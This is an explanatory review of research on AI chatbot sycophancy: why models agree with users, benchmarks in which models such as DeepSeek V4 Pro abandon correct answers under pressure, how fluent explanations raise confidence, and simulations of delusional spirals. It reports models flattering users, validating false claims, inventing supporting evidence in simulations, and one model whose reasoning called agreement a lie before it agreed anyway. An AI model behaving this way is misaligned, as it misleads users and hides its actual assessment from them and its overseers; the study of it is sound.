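# How AI chatbots can raise confidence in flawed theories, and how their persuasion differs from human persuasion

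## Why chatbots tend to agree with their users

AI chatbots answer typed messages using a language model, an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text. People ask them questions and also share their own ideas, from a hunch about an illness to a new theory of gravity. Chatbots usually give fluent, detailed replies, and they often agree with the user. Since 2022 researchers have measured how often this agreement makes the replies less accurate, and more recently whether it makes people more confident in false or unsupported claims.

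In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a stubborn user who believed that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weighing them. The sensors actually respond to metal. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, explained this correctly in its first reply and was still firm about it in its ninth, but in its twelfth it agreed that the lights weigh cars.

A chatbot can state facts, such as how a metal detector under the road works. It can also persuade, by moving a person towards a position that the persuader has chosen, or validate, by supporting a position that the person already holds or has just proposed. One message often mixes these, but in the traffic-light exchange the chatbot is mainly validating. A fact-checker could easily miss the problem, because every sentence about how a load sensor works might be true and the user would still go away with a false belief about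 traffic lights.

Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the evidence supports. Plenty of agreement is deserved, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only "inappropriate agreement", where the model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. A model can also be kind without being sycophantic. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, imagine a user whose friends have just humiliated them for believing that the earth is flat. A good reply can comfort the user and still say that the earth is round.

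### Confidence and accuracy

In this research, confidence is how likely a person thinks their belief is to be correct, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in each of a set of claims, about 80% of those claims are correct.

Suppose someone's theory consists of ten claims, six of which are true. They are 60% confident in each claim, so they are well calibrated. A chatbot then agrees with all ten without offering anything that would help tell the true claims from the false ones, and the person's confidence in each rises to 85%. They are now overconfident, because still only six claims are true. If they paid $85 for each of ten tickets, one per claim, that return $100 when the claim proves correct, they would spend $850 and get back $600. A useful conversation would have raised their confidence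 in the true claims and lowered it in the false ones.

Whether models are sycophantic is a separate question from whether real conversations with them make people more confident. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes experiments in which people became more certain after talking to a model that experimenters had told to agree. A model running as its maker supplied it did not make people's attitudes significantly more extreme.

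### How ratings reward agreement

The standard explanation for sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a group at the AI company Anthropic. The group tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one exchange, ChatGPT correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but when the user doubted this and asked if it was sure, it apologized and switched to India. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged it. Even when a user suggested a wrong answer while adding that they were "really not sure", accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

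This tendency might come from how developers train chatbots. The model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers then train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same message and pick the better one in each pair. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second system, the preference model, to predict which answers people will like. The chatbot's model then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well.

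Agreement can enter at the moment of picking. A rater who doesn't know the right answer has to go by how good a reply looks, and a well-argued reply that backs the user can look very good. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's own rating data. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and then fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

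P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A shows the feature more, −1 if B does, and 0 if they tie. Each α is the weight for that feature, inferred from the raters' choices, and σ converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though no single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points. The raters also rewarded truthfulness.

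A second test used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they chose false replies because they couldn't tell which argument was right, not out of vanity.

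On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to a longer account published within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the combined changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users in small trials had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The episode is consistent with the explanation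 that training on user ratings makes chatbots more agreeable, but it doesn't prove it, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 suggest that ratings deserve less of the blame than this history implies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working at Meta, graded 41,783 exchanges from three collections of human ratings. In the Anthropic collection that the 2023 work drew on, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more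 agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement therefore depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

In the other paper, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined when sycophancy appears during training. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on saved copies of three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy that they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The researchers acknowledge that human raters' preferences may still have had an indirect influence, because much of the fine-tuning data was written by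 larger commercial models that had been through preference training themselves. Sycophancy may also develop differently in larger models than the three tested.

Ratings are probably one cause among several. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Another cause, which arises only once a chatbot is in use, is giving it a profile of the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed such a profile just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven points across 14 models. Many chatbots now keep these profiles from earlier conversations.

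### How often models give way

The most quoted figure comes from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which put mathematical and medical questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and then objected to their answers. The models changed position in 58.19% of cases, but most of these changes were improvements. In 43.52% of all cases the model moved to a correct answer, and in roughly 15% it went from right to wrong. Objections with fabricated citations did the most to turn right answers into wrong ones.

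The wording of the user's objection also affects how often models give in. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, reran parts of the method on small open models. The share of replies that followed the user was 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points higher when the objection named a specific alternative answer than when it just said "you are wrong". A model's sycophancy rate therefore means little without the wording of the objections used to measure it.

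Newer tests use longer conversations and more recent models. In the experiment that produced the traffic-light exchange, Tang and colleagues pressed 100 false beliefs on each model for up to 25 turns, and counted a collapse only when the model asserted the false belief outright. These are the cumulative shares of conversations that had collapsed:

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
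|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

Between two and eight points of each total come from cases where the model was wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, which may have biased its own score. The simulated user was instructed to argue about traffic lights for 25 turns without conceding a point, which few real people would do.

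Pulipaka and colleagues tried to test models in conversations closer to ordinary life. Their simulated users ask for help with, for example, a complaint about a colleague, and push for the answer they want over five messages. Failure rates among eight models ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. In 94% of the failures that the judge cited, the problem appeared after the first reply, so a test that stops at one answer would miss most of them. These rates don't estimate how often users meet sycophancy in daily use, because the researchers built the scenarios to provoke it. They also wrote two versions of each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed only one version, they kept the version it failed.

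An instruction to put accuracy first sharply reduced failure rates, to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But it also made Gemini colder in scenarios about emotional support, where its replies failed to acknowledge or respect what the user had shared 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%.

The problem shows little sign of fading as models improve. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer products of September 2026, on decisions where the user already leaned one way. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and newer models favoured that leaning as much as older ones did. Models also approve of how users treat other people more often than human advisers do.

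### The user's word as evidence

The explanations above treat sycophancy as a kind of approval-seeking. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose a different explanation, at least for factual questions. A model should revise its answers when a conversation brings new information. They suggest that a sycophantic model does this but gives the user's unsupported assertions too much weight.

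Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of a belief in proportion to how well it predicts new evidence, suggests how much weight a model should give a user's opinion. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model puts 90% on the first. A user who is right 60% of the time on such questions picks the second. The odds for the second answer should go from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raises its probability from 10% to about 14%. If the user were right 90% of the time, it would rise to 50%. A model that switches to the user's answer has therefore given the user's opinion far too much weight. Shapira and colleagues offer Bayes' rule only as an ideal, since nobody knows these numbers in a real conversation.

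Researchers took multiple-choice questions that four recent models answered correctly and added one sentence backing a plausible wrong option. The sentence attributed that view to the user, a friend, a professor or a textbook. The models followed the credible sources far more often than they followed the user. When a professor and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the professor. In some runs, the researchers also told the models that only a private grader, and never the user, would see the reply. The wrong suggestion still swayed the models about as much, although it should have had less effect if they were seeking the user's approval.

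Reducing sycophancy may also make chatbots less willing to accept valid corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. On half of these questions the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, so Opus was rejecting good corrections as well as bad ones. Shapira and colleagues then took two small open models and set to zero 1,000 internal weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general ability, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

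The two explanations can both be true. Training on ratings could have taught models to give too much weight to what the user says, and that habit could persist even when a model is told that the user has left. Reducing this tendency may also have smaller drawbacks than the pruning experiment suggests. When Pulipaka and colleagues told eight models to put accuracy first, none failed a scenario by sticking to its position after the user produced real evidence, although that evidence may have been too clear to make the test difficult.

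The traffic-light conversation fits the updating account less well. DeepSeek V4 Pro writes out its reasoning before it replies. At the turn where it gave in, its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues found that the written reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analyzed, depending on the model. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces an answer, but these cases don't look like ones in which the user's evidence persuaded the model. A single sentence added to an exam question and a dozen rounds of insistence may produce agreement through different mechanisms. Shapira and colleagues themselves found no consistent sign that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise for a user's own work.

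## What fluent explanation does to belief in false claims

When a chatbot endorses a bad idea, it usually also explains why the idea is right. The explanation might persuade someone even when the endorsement alone would not. To separate the two effects, researchers show people model-written explanations while they judge news headlines or exam questions, where they have no theory of their own for the model to endorse.

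### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily someone takes in information. People tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth, even when its cause is irrelevant. They rate the saying "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than a version that ends in "unmasks" and doesn't rhyme. Printing a claim in a more readable color contrast has a similar effect, according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*.

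Most of the evidence comes from studies of repetition. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues, in which people judged the validity of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which is false. Two and four weeks later they judged more statements, some new and some repeated. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

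Repetition has a small but reliable effect on belief. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs of publication bias. In *The Trajectory of Truth* by Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), for example, 567 people gave repeated statements an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia up to 27 times and found that belief rose with the number of showings. They note that true statements tend to be easier to process in everyday life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth.

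Someone who develops a theory with a chatbot may read that theory many times in slightly different words. Rewording doesn't seem to weaken the effect of repetition on belief. In Ye and colleagues' data, the effect was 0.63 standard deviations for reworded statements and 0.36 for exact repeats, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was only 0.10 when people judged whether each statement was true on first reading it, compared with 0.47 when they read passively. Repetition could therefore make a flawed theory somewhat more believable, especially to someone who never checks it, but an effect this size wouldn't take anyone from doubt to near-certainty.

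### False labels and false explanations

An explanation also supplies reasons. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more a false label changes people's beliefs when it comes with false reasons. In the study, 589 people in the United States rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labeled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their ratings. One randomly chosen group saw only the labels, and the other also saw a short reason for each, written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

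Wrongly labeling false headlines as true raised belief in them by 0.71 points, and adding a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. Wrongly labeling true headlines as false lowered belief in them by 1.72 points, and adding a false explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. In both cases, the explanation's additional effect was a little under half that of the label.

Some of the AI's reasons wouldn't have supported its label even if they had been true. When the AI used one of these illogical reasons to defend a false headline, belief was 0.35 points lower than with a logically valid reason. That difference is about as large as the increase explanations had produced. But illogical reasons for doubting a true headline worked about as well as logical ones.

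Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had not planned the comparison and because honest explanations often confirm what a reader already thinks, which leaves less room for change.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, which may have made them feel knowledgeable. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) similarly argues that readers find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or only read a fluent one, so they may become more confident in their own grasp of a subject as well as in the AI's answer. If so, someone with a flawed theory could leave a conversation believing that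 they now understand why it works.

The researchers selected the explanations for quality, so GPT-3's typical output would probably have persuaded fewer people. But current models write much better than GPT-3 and can keep answering objections.

### Longer answers and surer readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether length alone makes an answer more convincing. Each of their 301 participants read answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. In one experiment, 122 participants saw the models' usual explanations. In another, 179 saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest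 had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and more confident in short ones than in bare answers. The data favored the first difference by 25 to 1 and the second by more than 100 to 1. The researchers also calculated how often participants gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, which would be 50% by guessing. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, so the extra text raised their confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

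With the models' usual explanations, participants scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78% on the same test. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations didn't convey it.

Most participants knew little about the topics, and on the multiple-choice questions they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Someone who asks a chatbot about a theory outside their own field is in a similar position.

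Newer experiments mostly agree that explanations do little to help people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but didn't improve their accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice more often with explanations (74.6%) than without them (69.9%), but overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Explanations like these can improve decisions if the AI is usually right, but they do little to help people reject its advice when it is wrong.

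Explanations don't always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 without an explanation, 5.78 with one kind of explanation and 5.70 with another. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on average) than when it was low (5.5 to 5.7).

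People may also catch errors more often in explanations of medium length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals checked 15 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5. The researchers had changed the conclusions of seven so that they no longer followed from the steps before them. Participants caught the error an estimated 54% of the time in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. These figures are very uncertain because so few people took part, and all the answers were between 42 and 150 words, far shorter than many chatbot replies.

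An explanation's content probably matters more than its length. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined a question-answering game in which people could switch to an AI's answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question, which people could check, increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### Missing hedges

Readers pay attention to expressions of doubt. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am not sure" greatly lowered participants' confidence. When the researchers kept only the ratings where an answer's wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

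But models often leave out the doubt. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. One question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete versions.

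Across both versions, models used a hedge such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was a reason to doubt an answer, but the lack of one was little reassurance. Judging the answers by their wording scored 56% on the same kind of test that Steyvers and colleagues gave their readers.

Asking a model how sure it is may not help much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

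Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this overconfidence. People like detailed explanations, so training on their ratings may favor convincing ones. And because models predict one word at a time, the words most likely to follow an answer may be an argument for it. If that is right, a chatbot that begins by calling a theory promising will tend to defend it.

### The look of expertise

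A chatbot can turn a rough idea into something like a scientific paper, with headings, defined terms and equations. Technical language is usually harder to read than plain language, so processing fluency can't fully explain why this would make an idea more convincing. A likelier reason is that writing such documents used to require training, so readers learned to associate them with experts. Headings and numbered steps also keep difficult material easy to follow.

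Suppose that 10 out of every 100 amateur theories are sound. Before chatbots, 9 of the sound ones looked professional, with proper equations and references, and so did 9 of the 90 unsound ones. A reader who saw a professional-looking theory could reasonably give it a 50% chance of being sound, because 9 of the 18 such theories were. Now suppose that chatbots make all 100 look professional. The chance falls to 10%, but a reader who relies on past experience will still put it at 50%. The amateur who proposed the theory may make the same mistake, even though they watched the chatbot add the equations.

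Correct technical details can support a false conclusion, as in the traffic-light conversation. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI system claiming that vaccine production is the main cause of climate change, citing emissions from lyophilization and chromatography. Manufacturers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that either adds much to emissions.

*When AI Persuades* by Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) is the most direct test of technical style. The researchers showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied the evidence, tone and layout of the explanations, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

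In about 65% of responses, people said they based their rating on the explanation. Their trust in these cases averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. This small difference probably exaggerates how easily people are fooled, because anyone who spotted a mistake would be more likely to say they relied on their own knowledge. When people relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

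The subject made a large difference to average trust:

| Subject | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 4.92 | 3.82 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

People were also good at doubting wrong answers to easy questions, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. A new theory in physics is more like a hard question, since few people can check it.

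Citations and statistics raised trust most consistently, while equations had less predictable effects. Fan and colleagues ranked combinations of styles by how much people trusted wrong answers in each combination, relative to right answers. Equations or proofs appeared in half of the ten most trusted combinations and in all of the ten least trusted. With over 100 combinations, the exact ranking is unreliable, but it gives little reason to think that adding an equation always makes a claim more believable. The experiment also used answers to other people's questions, and readers may be less critical when the equations support their own idea.

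As people see more AI writing, they might learn to distrust polished text. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research in which people learned to associate fluency with falsehood, and the illusory truth effect reversed. Fan and colleagues found some signs of wariness, but mainly towards tone. In most subject areas, people trusted flattering or emotional explanations less than neutral ones. They still trusted explanations with citations more, even though they knew an AI had written them. Trust also fell gradually when participants repeatedly noticed wrong answers, and recovered after a run of correct ones. Readers who can't spot the errors wouldn't have this reason to become more careful.

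## The case that agreeable AI creates unwarranted certainty

Someone who brings their own theory to a chatbot has a stake in the answer, whereas people who judge headlines or exam answers usually don't. They also influence the chatbot's replies by saying what they believe. The case against agreeable AI starts with the user treating those replies as evidence about the theory, even though their own opinion helped shape them.

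According to this argument, a person could become nearly certain of something false even if every reply were true and they weighed each one correctly.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

Suppose someone suspects that a certain diet cures migraines and asks a chatbot. The chatbot could describe randomly chosen cases, including people who tried the diet and got no better, or it could describe the kind of case that would be common if the diet worked. In 2026 researchers used Bayesian updating to work out how the second kind of reply affects belief.

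The user starts with several hypotheses and gives each a probability, p(h). They mention one of them, h*, and the chatbot replies with an example, d. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws them from p(d | h*), which means that each example turns up as often as it would if h* were true. The user takes it for an ordinary example and applies Bayes' rule:

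p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d | h) is how likely the example would be if h were true, and p(d) is how likely the user thought the example was, averaged across the hypotheses.

Now take a large group of users who all start with the same probabilities and who mention each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so that one with a probability of 30% comes up in 30% of conversations. To find how often the chatbot gives example d across the whole group, add up over every h*:

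Σ p(h*) p(d | h*) = p(d)

This is exactly how often the users expected to see it. Their average belief in any hypothesis h afterwards, adding up over every possible example, is therefore

Σ p(d) p(h | d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

The group's average belief hasn't changed. This calculation doesn't use the true state of the world, so the average would end up the same whatever the truth was.

But each user becomes surer of their own guess. On average, their belief in it changes to

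p(h*) × Σ p(d | h*)² / p(d)

The sum is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the guess makes every example exactly as likely as the user already thought it was.

For example, suppose 100 users consider two theories, A and B, equally likely, and half mention A and half mention B. If A is true, 60% of examples favor A, and if B is true, 40% do. After one example, the users who mentioned A give it a 52% probability on average, and those who mentioned B give A 48%. After 60 examples, a typical user who mentioned A has seen 36 that favor A and 24 that favor B, and is more than 99% sure of A. A typical user who mentioned B is equally sure of B. The average probability given to A is still 50%, but about half the users are now nearly certain of the wrong theory. If the examples had come from the world, nearly all the users would have moved towards the right theory.

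These users are mistaken only about where the examples come from. If they knew that the chatbot had matched the examples to their guess, they would know that the examples were not evidence for it.

### A test with a number puzzle

The same researchers tested their prediction on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule and tries to work out the rule from further sequences. A natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two, but in this version they only had to be even. A player who guesses "up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 will become more confident because both sequences fit, but won't find out that 14, 90, 6 also follows the rule.

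Participants told an AI system their guess, got new sequences, and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The researchers compared five groups. The first used the default GPT-5.1. The second used a model instructed to give sequences that confirmed their guess, and the third used one instructed to give sequences that disconfirmed it. The fourth used a model that merely flattered them. The fifth got random sequences of even numbers, whatever they had guessed.

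With random sequences, 29.5% of people found the rule. With the default model 5.9% did, which is only six or seven people in a group of a little over 100. Between the first and third rounds, average confidence changed as follows:

| Condition | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Model told to confirm the guess | +9.5 |
| Default model | +5.4 |
| Model told to disconfirm the guess | −20.6 |
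| Random sequences | −56.8 |

The flattered group's average change was between the two extremes. Since few people in any group found the rule, losing confidence was usually the right response. Even among people who never found it, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the model confirmed their guesses and fell by 15.8 points when it disconfirmed them.

The default model itself had a small effect on confidence, which varied a lot from person to person. The bigger difference was in how much people came to doubt their guesses. Most players who saw random sequences soon learned that their guess was too narrow, while players with the default model rarely saw anything that contradicted theirs.

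More people found the rule with the flattering model than with the default one, so compliments seem to have mattered less than the choice of examples. A chatbot could therefore have this effect while sounding neutral, and the effect may not even come from approval-seeking. The researchers suggest that when a user states a guess and asks for help, a model may respond as if the user had asked for supporting examples.

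Two of the researchers' planned comparisons were not statistically significant, including the one between the confidence gains of 9.5 and 5.4 points. In a follow-up test, the researchers concluded that the default model and the one told to confirm had equivalent effects on confidence. But they counted any difference of up to 11.3 points as equivalent, which is twice the default model's effect. Participants also dropped out at different rates across conditions, so the groups that finished may not have been comparable.

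The puzzle also leaves out much of what a chatbot can do. The players had only number sequences to learn from, whereas a chatbot can tell someone with a theory about treating migraines that a clinical trial found no benefit. People also have little stake in a rule about even numbers. The researchers note that people might hold political or social beliefs more firmly, but that models might also give more cautious answers to avoid offending them.

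### How a conversation can spiral

In a long conversation, the user's growing confidence also affects what they say next. In a delusional spiral, agreement and confidence reinforce each other until the user is nearly certain of something false. Another group of researchers simulated this process in 2026, after reports of people who had become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs while talking to chatbots.

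The simulated user weighs a true view against a false one and starts out giving each a 50% probability. In each round, the user states one of the two views, choosing each with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, and the user updates by Bayes' rule. The researchers set how often the chatbot is sycophantic. When it is, it gives whatever evidence best supports the view the user just stated, and in the first version of the simulation it can make this evidence up. Otherwise, it reports a fact at random. The user treats every reply as an impartial report.

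In this simulated world, each fact has a 60% chance of favoring the true view and a 40% chance of favoring the false one. A reply that supports a view therefore multiplies the user's odds on that view by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One such reply raises the user's confidence from 50% to 60%. If supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by three, confidence reaches 77%, and with a lead of six it reaches 92%. With a lead of 12, the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and the user is more than 99% sure.

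Fewer than one in 100 users of an impartial chatbot would ever receive 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones, however long they talked. With a chatbot that always agrees and can invent evidence, half of users end up certain of the false view. Users start undecided, so the first few opinions they happen to express largely determine which view the chatbot keeps confirming.

The researchers describe their simulated user as an ideal reasoner, and conclude that delusional spirals can occur without lazy or irrational thinking. That conclusion holds only if it is reasonable to assume that the chatbot is impartial. In further simulations, users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic spiraled less often, but some still did.

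The calculation also assumes that every reply contains new evidence. If a chatbot praises a theory 12 times based on the same argument, the odds should go up by a factor of 1.5 only once, which leaves the user at 60%. Real users may not notice the repetition, especially when each reply words the argument differently. Nobody knows how much weight people give to each reply, so the simulation can show how a spiral might happen but can't predict how often.

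There is some evidence of this kind of loop in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzes chat logs from people with delusional beliefs, many of whom thought that the chatbot was sentient or that they had discovered some pseudoscientific theory. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and the people did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. But the logs all came from people with delusional beliefs, so they don't show how often agreement leads to delusion, and the better fit doesn't prove that the chatbots' messages caused those beliefs.

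### Misleading people with true facts

An obvious remedy is to stop chatbots from making things up. The researchers simulated this too, by limiting the chatbot to true facts.

A chatbot that states only true facts can still mislead by leaving others out. For instance, it might tell someone who believes a vaccine causes a certain illness about people who fell ill a week after the injection. If it doesn't mention that just as many unvaccinated people fell ill that week, these cases will seem to support the false belief.

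In each round of the simulation, the chatbot chooses between two facts, each with a 40% chance of favoring the false view. When the user states the false view, the chatbot can support it unless both facts favor the true one. Both facts favor the true view 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the chatbot has a supporting fact the other 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot, which picks a fact at random, would support the false view only 40% of the time.

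When the user states the true view, a chatbot that wants to please them will give a misleading fact only if it has nothing else, which happens 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the time. The user's current belief therefore determines how often the evidence misleads them. These are the shares of replies that favor the false view, if the sycophantic chatbots try to please the user every time:

| User's confidence in the false view | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic, true facts only | Sycophantic, can invent evidence |
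|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% | 99% |

An undecided user gets the same mix of facts from the sycophantic chatbot as from the impartial one. A user who already leans towards the truth gets better evidence from the sycophantic chatbot and will reach the right answer faster. But once a user is more than about 71% confident in the false view, most of the facts they hear support it, and each of those makes the next fact more likely to support it too. An undecided user passes this point after hearing three more misleading facts than accurate ones.

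Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) reached a similar result in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, using a more general mathematical model that also includes the user's love of flattery and the quality of their sources. In this model, sycophantic feedback past a critical threshold keeps strengthening whatever view the user started with. The user can then settle into either of two stable opinions, one of them delusional.

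Users spiraled less often when the chatbot was limited to facts than when it could make things up. But they spiraled more often as the factual chatbot became more sycophantic, and the increase was statistically significant even when only 10% of its replies were meant to please them.

Giving the chatbot only two facts to choose from may also understate the problem. With five, it could support the false view 92% of the time. A real subject may offer hundreds, so a chatbot could nearly always find a true statement that seems to favor the user's theory. Unlike the simulated user, however, real users can get information elsewhere.

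### Political opinions

The simulated user goes wrong by assuming that the chatbot is impartial, and many real users seem to assume the same. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased.

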